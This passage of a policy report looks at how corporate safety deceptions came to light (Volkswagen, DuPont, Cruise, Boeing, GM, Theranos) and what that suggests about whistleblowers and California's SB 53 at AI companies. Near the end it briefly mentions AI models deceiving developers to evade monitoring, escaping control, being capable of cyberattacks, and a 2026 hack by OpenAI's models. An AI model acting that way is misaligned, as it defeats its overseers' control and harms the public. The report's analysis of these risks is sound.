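Once regulators knew what to look for, they found the next deception much faster. In March 2015 Audi told California's regulator that its larger diesel engines did not have the same problem, and got approval to sell them the next day. In November, a little over seven months later, the EPA said that they did. Volkswagen publicly denied this the same day, but 17 days later Audi conceded that the larger engines had a defeat device too.

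Outsiders can test released AI models in a similar way, but they need to vary the test. Regulators tested the cars in a laboratory for years and found nothing, because Volkswagen had designed its software to pass that test. Similarly, researchers who only rerun a developer's published benchmark may get the same flattering result.

In the weeks before the announcement, a Volkswagen lawyer told engineers to check their documents because an order to preserve them was coming, and several took this as a hint to delete them. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many of them. The deletions didn't change how much the cars emitted, but they could have mattered much more in a case that rested on documents alone.

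### DuPont's files

DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a West Virginia plant. Federal law required the company to tell the EPA immediately if it learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk to health or the environment. According to EPA (2013), by May 1981 DuPont had studied pregnant workers and their children and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. EWG, an environmental campaign group, also cites a 1981 finding of birth defects in two of seven children of exposed workers, and a 1984 finding of PFOA in an Ohio town's public water supply. By 1987, DuPont understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.

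Outsiders could have had the water tested, but a laboratory finds an unfamiliar chemical only if asked to look for it, and few people outside the industry had reason to ask about PFOA. The harm was also slow, and people who fall ill after years of drinking contaminated water can rarely tell what caused it.

DuPont's secret came out because cattle died on a farm near its plant. The New York Times' *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (2016) recounts that the farmer, Wilbur Tennant, filmed froth on the creek where his animals drank and said on the tape that someone was covering up what had happened. Local lawyers, politicians, journalists and veterinarians turned him away. In 1999 Rob Bilott, a lawyer whose firm usually defended companies, sued DuPont on his behalf. DuPont resisted handing over its documents, so Bilott asked for a court order in the fall of 2000 and got it. The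 company then sent him more than 110,000 pages, some of them half a century old. According to the article, he spent months on his office floor putting them in order, and thought he might be the first person to have gone through them all.

Bilott wrote to several government agencies on March 6, 2001. The EPA sent DuPont questions in July, and DuPont replied that it understood his letter had partly prompted them. The EPA's later complaint alleged failures to report from June 1981 to March 2001, which gives the lag of almost twenty years. The true lag is probably a little longer, because Bilott's letter reached officials before the information became public. The EPA still relied on Bilott for evidence after that, and in September 2004 he sent it blood test results that DuPont had not submitted.

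DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently and admitted no liability, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005), so its intent remains in dispute. DuPont also mostly stayed silent, which is not always a misrepresentation in the sense used here. But when the law requires companies to report risks, a regulator that receives no report will naturally assume there is nothing to report.

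An AI company's records of internal tests and incidents are about as hard for outsiders to get as DuPont's were. A court can order a company to hand them over, but someone first has to suffer a harm they can see, suspect the company and find a lawyer. The records also have to survive until then, and Bilott was lucky that DuPont had kept fifty years of documents.

### When accidents expose a deception

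A dramatic accident can bring a deception to light within weeks, as it did at Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. In a video call the next morning, employees left the dragging out of their summary of the accident. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. The written report that afternoon and another report ten days after the crash also left out the dragging.

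However, Cruise had given NHTSA the full video the day after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for the rest of the footage. On October 24 it suspended the company's permits and made the matter public. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed regulators. The Justice Department also opened an inquiry (Liedtke, 2024). Cruise could not keep up its account for long because the regulator had received both the misleading report and the video that contradicted it. But an incident notice under California's AI law needs only a short description, so officials may have nothing to compare it with.

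Boeing's case shows that it also matters which officials have the evidence. Its 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2015 Boeing told the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides on pilot training that MCAS activated only in a rare high-speed turn. Boeing later extended it to almost the plane's whole speed range. The company admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that it told the FAA staff who check airworthiness about this change, but did not tell the training group.

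On November 15, 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane noticed the change in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The honest error became a deception because the two pilots did not correct it. If the FAA had required simulator training, airlines would have had to pay much more to adopt the plane. The training group agreed to leave MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals did not mention it either. The group learned the truth only after a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. IndustryWeek's *737 MAX* (2024) dates Boeing's acknowledgment that MCAS played a role in the crashes to April 4, 2019. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

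Without a crash, the pilots might have stayed silent for as long as the plane was in service. Some people at the FAA had the correct information about MCAS for at least part of the time, but the people who had received the false account did not.

### Why GM's crashes took years to expose the defect

Accidents exposed GM much more slowly. The ignition switch in several of its small cars turned too easily, so a bump from the driver's knee could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. GM told a newspaper in June 2005 that it did not consider the problem a safety issue. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), the company admits that some staff understood by the spring of 2012 that the switch could stop the airbags from working. The law gave GM five working days to report a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months, announcing the recall in February 2014.

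The lag is thus almost nine years from the false statement, but less than two from when GM knew it was false. In 2005 the engineers had apparently not realized that the switch affected the airbags. But a manager kept the word "stall" out of a notice to dealers that year to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, so even then GM was not simply mistaken.

The crashes were scattered over many years and places, and each could have had its own cause. A police officer in Wisconsin linked the switch to the airbags in a February 2007 report on a crash that had killed two teenagers. GM had a copy in its files that year, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion about the crash two months after the officer. Good evidence against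 GM's claim existed outside the company seven years before the recall, but nobody acted on it. GM at first acknowledged 15 deaths, but IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the confirmed number at 124.

One engineer made the pattern much harder to see by approving a better switch in 2006 without changing its part number, so investigators could not understand why only the older cars had the problem. An expert working for a plaintiff took switches apart and compared them, and the plaintiff's lawyer showed X-rays of the difference when he questioned the engineer under oath in April 2013. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, told the U.S. Senate that only this comparison made GM staff realize that the switch had changed, and that they still took another 10 months to recall the car (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate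 Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*).

Settling lawsuits can also help keep a defect hidden. In July 2013 GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury would find the switch defective and that the plaintiff could argue GM had known for nine years. The company settled the case at the end of August for $5 million, so no jury heard the evidence in open court. Settlements often also require secrecy, which keeps later victims' lawyers from learning what earlier ones found. It is hard to tell how much time such secrecy added in GM's case, because the company's own delays could account for most of the final months.

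### What outsiders could have checked at Theranos

Theranos began selling blood tests in pharmacies in September 2013. In October 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own machine and most of the rest on ordinary commercial ones. Former employees were among the newspaper's sources. In 2018 the SEC charged the company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

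Customers could have had the same blood tested at Theranos and at another laboratory. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, did this with 60 healthy volunteers and found that Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as other laboratories did. But they published in 2016, after the newspaper had exposed the company. As with Volkswagen, outsiders could have checked the product long before anyone published the results of doing so. Comparing results also could not have shown which machine Theranos used. To learn that, someone had to see inside the laboratory or talk to people who worked there.

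Likewise, a released AI model's answers cannot show whether the safety team had three weeks to test it or three days.

### Why six cases give no rate

These cases cannot show how likely a safety deception is to come out, because all six did. The average of their lags is also a poor guide to how long exposure usually takes. Leaving out deceptions that stayed hidden makes exposure look too fast, but relying on famous cases makes it look too slow, because they often became famous by lasting long enough to do great damage. A company that misstated a test result and corrected it a week later would probably not have made the list. We cannot tell from these cases which bias is larger.

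The causes of short and long lags are a little easier to study because prosecutors and investigators reconstructed events in detail, but six cases are too few to separate one cause from another. At Cruise, a shocking accident and a regulator that had the video both helped expose the deception, and either might have been enough. The number of employees who knew seems to have mattered less than one might expect. At Volkswagen, an employee told regulators only after outsiders had found the excess emissions. Theranos is the only one of the six cases in which former employees helped expose the deception in the first place.

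Chance played a large part in the slowest cases. If GM had settled a few months earlier, the plaintiff's lawyer might never have confronted the engineer with the X-rays. If Tennant had not found a lawyer, DuPont's documents might have stayed secret.

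## Who exposes wrongdoing, and what makes insiders speak

Six cases are too few to show who usually exposes a company. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) identified who first revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 64 cases the company revealed the fraud itself, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees were first to reveal 17% of the other 152, more than any other group.

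### The first revealer

The researchers began with 2,171 securities class actions filed from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, along with a few others that looked weak. Most of the remaining suits settled, so intent is again unproven.

The researchers searched the news from three months before each alleged fraud began until the settlement, which produced about 800 articles per case. A law student and at least one of the three researchers separately coded whose action had started the exposure, and a year later the researchers coded every case again without looking at the first answers. The source they identified was often not the person the press later celebrated. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron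 Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. As a check, they looked at share prices around the dates they had chosen. The stock fell 20% on average over two days, so investors seem to have learned something new.

| Who first revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
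| Regulators other than the SEC | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The figure for employees is probably too low. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter and the article mentioned no source, Dyck and colleagues credited the journalist. If all the journalists' cases had started that way, the employees' share would be 30%. Journalists matter more in big cases. The media's share rose to 24% when the researchers weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed.

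Employees and industry regulators do well at exposing wrongdoing because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, while short sellers have to search for it. Employees in healthcare had a further advantage because they could sometimes collect a reward.

About half the cases in the table were exposed by people who work with traded shares or company accounts: short sellers, analysts, auditors, the SEC, shareholders and their lawyers. These people have little reason to check how a developer tested a model, and few ways to do it. Unless someone else takes their place, employees, journalists and specialized regulators will have to expose most false claims about internal safety work, and the journalists and regulators will often depend on employees for evidence.

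### What it costs to speak

Employees revealed 27 of the frauds, and more than a third of those employees hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% (about 14 of 17 people) said their employer had fired them, pressured them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment. The lawyer for a whistleblower at Xerox said his client had a great career but would never get another job in corporate America.

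These employees all decided that speaking was worth the risk, so people who stayed silent may have expected worse. But some of the 17 may have spoken only after losing their jobs. Five sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether these five were fired for complaining internally or went public in revenge for being fired.

Within a year of breaking a fraud story, 18% of the journalists had been promoted and none demoted, compared with 10% promoted and 12% demoted among colleagues in similar jobs at the same publications. But half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Revealing a fraud also gave auditors no measurable advantage in winning new clients. An outside assessor whom an AI developer selects and pays could likewise lose the developer's business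 by revealing wrongdoing.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that allows for missing information. At least 27% were harassed, at least 20% lost their jobs unjustly, and four of the 30 received death threats. Speaking out harmed the careers of about half and helped those of at least 17%.

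The rate of retaliation is lower than the 82% in the older study, perhaps because that figure includes changed duties and relies on employees' allegations. At either rate, though, an insider who speaks under their own name is more likely than not to face retaliation.

It is less clear that legal protection makes people more willing to speak. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of public companies new protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it affected who revealed fraud. Auditors revealed 24% of frauds after the reforms of that period, up from 6% before, which fits with new standards that gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The data end in 2004, so the test covers only about two years of the new protection, and employees may have needed longer to learn about it or trust it. Even when a court orders back pay, a ban on retaliation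 can't do much to stop former colleagues from shunning a whistleblower or other companies from refusing to hire someone known for going to the press.

At least 47% of the whistleblowers in the 30-case sample spoke up despite the prospect of losing friends or standing. Whistleblowers in AI may have more to lose than usual. Beri and Baker point out that the industry is fairly close-knit and that staff at top developers may be giving up very lucrative careers. An engineer who leaves a bank after reporting fraud can write software almost anywhere, but only a few companies train frontier models, and the people who hire for them tend to know each other.

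### How long insiders wait

At least 67% of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of them first went to someone inside the organization. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside it.

The wrongdoing went on for longer. It was ongoing in 80% of the cases, and in the 19 of these with a known end date it lasted a median of three years. The mean was about seven years, partly because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. Since most whistleblowers reported within a year of finding out, much of that time probably passed before they found out or after they first reported.

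A first report to a manager gives the organization a chance to correct the problem, and many problems that employers fix this way never become public. It also warns a dishonest organization, which can then reassure the employee, take them off the project or alter the records. Volkswagen's engineers complained internally in 2006, and the company carried on.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who eventually succeeded, and mostly famous ones. This makes insiders look faster and more effective than they are. Suppose that of 100 insiders who discover wrongdoing at different companies, 40 report it within a year, 20 report it later and 40 never do. Half of the early reports lead to a well-known scandal, but only a quarter of the late ones do, because witnesses have left and records have disappeared. Overall, 40% of the insiders report within a year and 25% succeed.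 A researcher who samples from the well-known scandals will find 20 early reporters and five late ones, and will conclude that 80% of insiders report within a year and that all of them succeed.

Only 13% of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample sought anonymity, while more than a third of the employees in the older study hid their identity. This difference shows the sample's bias, since people who stay anonymous seldom end up on lists of notable whistleblowers. As with the famous industrial cases, the bias toward well-known cases may also make the three-year duration too long.

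Studying people who knew and said nothing would be more informative, but they are hard to find. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who knew the same things and stayed silent. They used it when judging motives, but it was too patchy to publish. A survey could ask employees at many companies what wrongdoing they had noticed and what they did about it, although people who broke the law might not answer honestly.

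### Whether money makes people speak

At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers had moral reasons, at least a third held a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the 27% figure is not evidence that rewards are ineffective.

Healthcare offers a better test of whether rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for a large part of American healthcare, so employees there have a better chance of a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14% of those in other industries. The percentages imply about 9 of 22 cases in healthcare and 18 of 130 elsewhere.

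The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but healthcare might differ from other industries in more than its rewards. Regulation by itself did not predict more revelations by employees, as it would if working in a heavily regulated industry made them more sensitive to wrongdoing. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let staff see more of what executives do. Employees did reveal more fraud in industries with flatter hierarchies, but accounting for this did not shrink the healthcare effect. Rewards also did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, since a smaller share of the suits against healthcare companies were frivolous. It remains possible that healthcare fraud is easier for staff to recognize, because a nurse, for example, knows whether a patient received the treatment on the bill.

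Three of the whistleblowers in these cases collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though such suits can take five or ten years. Without a program of this kind, an insider has few ways to profit from what he knows. A former trainee at the energy company Dynegy tried betting against its stock until he realized this was illegal insider trading. He then offered his information to a short seller, who paid nothing, and to a newspaper, which refused to pay. In the end he got only a small consulting contract from a plaintiffs' lawyer.

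Experiments can separate the effect of money from everything else about an industry. Typically, volunteers play employees who see a manager cheat and can report it at some cost to themselves, and only some of them can earn a reward for reporting. Beri and Baker cite a review by Wallmeier (2023), which found that rewards make people more likely to report. Results are mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives. Volunteers risk a few dollars rather than a career, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

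Laboratory work also suggests that public attention makes people more likely to report a fraud when outsiders can see the harm it does, and less likely when outsiders cannot. If this holds outside the laboratory, public attention would tend to discourage insiders from reporting false safety claims, because a developer that skips a safety test usually harms nobody visibly.

Economic theory also supports rewards, with reservations. Bigus and Momsen (2023) write in *Whistleblowing* that rewards strengthen incentives to expose corporate misconduct but may have undesirable side effects. One worry is that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than whether any succeed. If regulators often punished innocent companies, a company would gain little by obeying the rules.

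### What happens to tips

The SEC has run a reward program since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case if the sanctions exceed $1 million. In fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The year before, it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people.

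The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 tips, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. Everyone else sent about 15,000, up from about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, which excludes the same two people. Only 11% of all the tips concerned corporate disclosures and finances, the category closest to a misleading claim about safety. Most of the others concerned market manipulation, investment scams and similar matters.

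Few tips lead to an award or an enforcement case. In 2025, the SEC paid about one person for every 300 tips it received, excluding tips from the two prolific senders. This is only a rough guide to a whistleblower's chances, because awards come years after the tips that earned them and many tips are worthless. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, of which 113 followed up on convictions, injunctions and similar orders. Even if each of the other 235 had started with a different tip, and tips had arrived at 2025's rate, only about one tip in 64 would have led to a case.

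An employee with documents should do much better than the average person who sends a tip, but the reward may still not cover the loss. Suppose an engineer at an AI company would give up $2 million in pay and stock by reporting a false safety claim. The average award in 2026 was about $2.4 million, so the engineer would need a chance of more than 80% of receiving one to break even, and few people could be that confident. In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people, some because its staff had not used their information. The engineer would also get nothing if the false claim did not break securities law or led to sanctions of less than $1 million.

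For this reason Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should receive a higher percentage than the SEC pays, unless the fines are very large. They draw on theoretical work by Givati (2016), in which the best reward rises with both the company's gain from breaking the law and the whistleblower's personal cost. Both could be very high at a leading AI developer. But the reward should stay below the fine, because otherwise an employee and a company could break the law together and split the profit.

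The SEC's figures don't show how many frauds would have stayed hidden without its whistleblower program. A rise in tips could come from more fraud, from publicity about large awards, or from a few people submitting many tips. The prospect of an award also doesn't always make whistleblowers report quickly. In 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long.

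Even a tip that leads to a case stays out of public view until the SEC files or settles the case, which can be years later.

### From noticing to publication

To expose a false safety claim, an insider has to notice that something is wrong, understand that it contradicts what the company has said, and report it to someone outside. That person then has to believe the report, and finally the evidence has to become public.

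Insiders' failure to recognize a misrepresentation may be a bigger obstacle to exposure than it looks. An engineer who knows that the company cut a test short may not have read the system card that describes the test as complete, and the person who wrote the card may not know that the test was cut short. In the 30-case sample, at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, probably because people who have only one piece of the evidence rarely become whistleblowers.

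Insiders may also struggle to be believed. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in the sample had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Their doubts had some basis, as the Madoff case shows. The office that sorts the SEC's tips has only 30 to 50 employees, according to a source that Beri and Baker cite. Laboratory experiments have also found that baseless reports make prosecutors less willing to investigate, which hurts people with genuine ones. If the report makes a technical claim about AI, a reporter or official may also need an expert to judge whether a test result matters.

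The chances at each step multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 60%, 8%. Delays add up, so exposure can take years even if no single step takes more than one. If it takes six months for someone to notice, six more for them to report, a year to convince an official or editor and another six months to publish, the exposure lag is two and a half years.

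In practice several people may see the same evidence, and only one of them has to report it. Let k be the number of people who see it, and let q be the chance that any one of them notices, understands and reports it outside. Let b be the chance that the recipient believes the report and s the chance that the evidence then becomes public. If the insiders act independently,

Pr(exposure) = [1 − (1 − q)^k] × b × s

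Nobody has measured these quantities for AI companies, so these values are only illustrative. Suppose half of the people who see the evidence notice the problem, half of those understand it, and a tenth of those report it outside the company. Then q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5%. Suppose also that b and s are both 60%.

| People who see the evidence | Chance that at least one reports it outside | Chance that it becomes public |
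|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% |
| 100 | 92% | 33% |

The number of people who know makes a large difference at first. A claim that 20 people could contradict is more than three times as likely to be exposed as one that five people could. But the chance in the last column cannot exceed 36%, however many people know, because b × s is 0.36. This limit is somewhat too low, since a second report might convince an official or reporter who ignored the first.

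The assumption that each person decides independently is more generous, because people who work together share the same managers, the same stock and often the same view of the company. Suppose that in half of all companies the culture keeps everyone from reporting anything outside, and that in the other half each person is twice as likely to report as in the table. The average employee is still as willing to report as before, but with 100 people who see the evidence, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 92% to 50%. With five people, it hardly changes. This may partly explain why Volkswagen's secret lasted so long.

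If 20 people know a secret, the table's assumptions imply that its chance of exposure would rise from 14% to 23% if a reward or a better law doubled the share of people willing to report outside the company, from 10% to 20%. Making reports more convincing, so that recipients believed 90% of them instead of 60%, would help almost as much, raising the chance to 21%. Both changes together would raise it to 35%. Documents are the most obvious way to make a report convincing, but an employee who copies them may break a confidentiality agreement and is easier to identify.

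## Reporting channels and legal protection for AI company staff

Most technology companies make employees sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI also made departing staff promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The public learned of this in May 2024, after about five years, and the scandal helped persuade lawmakers to protect AI whistleblowers. New laws now cover many reports of misleading safety claims, but they mostly direct those reports to officials who keep them confidential.

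### OpenAI's exit agreements

The news site Vox revealed the terms. According to its reporter Kelsey Piper, whom Futurism quotes, the agreement forbade former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, add that it would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The termination papers gave people 60 days to sign, according to a Vox passage that Hasnain reproduces on a personal website.

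Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders, reports that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. He described his decision on the forum LessWrong, and his refusal brought the practice to light. By then the terms had bound more than 500 former employees, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

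OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. If his account is right, the practice stayed secret for 4.4 to 5.4 years, but for only about a month after the company recognized the problem. OpenAI had apparently made no public claim about its exit terms, so this was a hidden practice and not strictly a misrepresentation. It is still one of the few secrets at a frontier developer whose duration anyone can measure.

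The delay is more striking because more than 500 people knew. Only one publicly refused, a rate of about 0.2% per person, which is less than a tenth of the 2.5% in the earlier illustration of how insiders expose a false claim. Other secrets may come out more easily, because this one was itself a means of keeping people quiet, and each person who knew could lose a large amount of money by mentioning it.

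Evidence against OpenAI's response came out within four days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized on X on Saturday, May 18. In the post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. The following Wednesday, Vox obtained leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it is evidence against his account. By then a reporter was already looking for documents, and the affair had caused unrest among the staff, according to Windows Central.

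On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception may matter because the people who negotiated their own exit terms could include some of the best-informed. The LessWrong post that AIWI cites found only five former employees whose release was publicly confirmed, though others may have had no reason to announce theirs.

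The agreements may also have kept people from talking to the government. In a July 2024 letter, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts could have penalized staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and required staff to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. The whistleblowers argued that this broke federal law, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The public learned of the complaint only because The Washington Post obtained the letter.

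A few weeks after the Vox story, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal.

### What California's law protects

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of the law. Until 2026, it was doubtful whether this covered a researcher who reported that a system card hid a bad test result, if the company had broken no other law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, largely settled this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports such a statement is now reporting a violation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization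 LawAI, notes that this protection is new for employees who correct what a company says about its safety framework, and that it applies only when they go to the authorities.

The table applies the same example to the other main laws.

| Law | Does it protect the researcher? | Who may receive the report | How the public could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk or the company's own safety framework | A superior, the Attorney General or a federal authority | The Attorney General sues |
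| New York's general whistleblower law | Probably, if the claim breaks a law or hides a danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body | Officials act publicly |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, if the claim may breach EU law | The company, the authorities and sometimes the press | Officials act publicly, or the researcher goes to the press |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | It would, if the claim hides a substantial and specific danger | The company or government officials | Officials act publicly |
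| Federal securities law | Yes, if the claim misleads investors | A supervisor or the SEC | The SEC or investors sue |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. A system card that understated a chatbot's tendency to encourage self-harm would probably fall outside this definition, even if the chatbot contributed to hundreds of deaths, because those deaths would not come from a single incident.

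Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case in which a routine test finds that a new model can, with a little manipulation, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether the company had broken any law. Even under SB 53, the company might not have violated the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because the damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold and a human hacker would be directing the model.

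A second ban might help the researcher more. It forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. If the system card falsely implied that the company had applied the safeguards its framework requires, the researcher could report that. But companies write their own frameworks, so a vague framework gives employees less to report.

An employee who reports a statement can still be protected even if the law's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements covers the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Suppose managers left out a test result because they sincerely and reasonably thought the test was faulty, but never explained this to the employee who ran it. If the company fired that employee for reporting the omission, the employee would have a claim even though the company's statement was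 lawful.

Staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a law. LawAI finds it unclear who belongs to this group. It could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, depending on how broadly the law is read. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, though developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of flaws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

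Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and they need to show only that their report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case is pending, and can award attorney's fees. The amount of money an employee could recover is less certain. LawAI expects that a whistleblower could claim damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the statute for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts further litigation over what courts can award.

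The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large under the law, takes in that much in under eleven minutes. Large developers face a higher fine for misleading statements, up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no civil penalty for those that do.

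It isn't always clear which companies SB 53 covers. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under this definition in January 2026, and only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Developers often keep secret how much computing power they use, so an employee at another company might not know whether the law applies. When a state department recommends changes to these definitions, the law directs it to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

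### Why a report to the state may stay secret

The researcher may take the evidence to California's Attorney General, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect taking it to a newspaper, even in an emergency. The law also exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General may pass the reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of them, containing only anonymized and aggregated information. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, so the public would most likely learn of a particular false claim through a state lawsuit against the company.

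A law like this could increase reporting but reduce public exposure. In the earlier example, 20 people saw the evidence, and each had a 2.5% chance of reporting it outside the company. Suppose legal protection doubles that chance to 5%, but everyone now reports to officials, who make public 30% of the reports they believe, instead of the earlier 60%. The chance that someone reports rises from 40% to 64%, while the chance of exposure falls from 14% to 12%. These figures are invented, and officials might still make the company correct its behavior privately. But people who judge a company by whether anything has become public would be slightly less informed.

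The same secrecy applies to incident reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If a company reports an incident and then publicly denies it, the state will have evidence of the lie, but journalists cannot request it.

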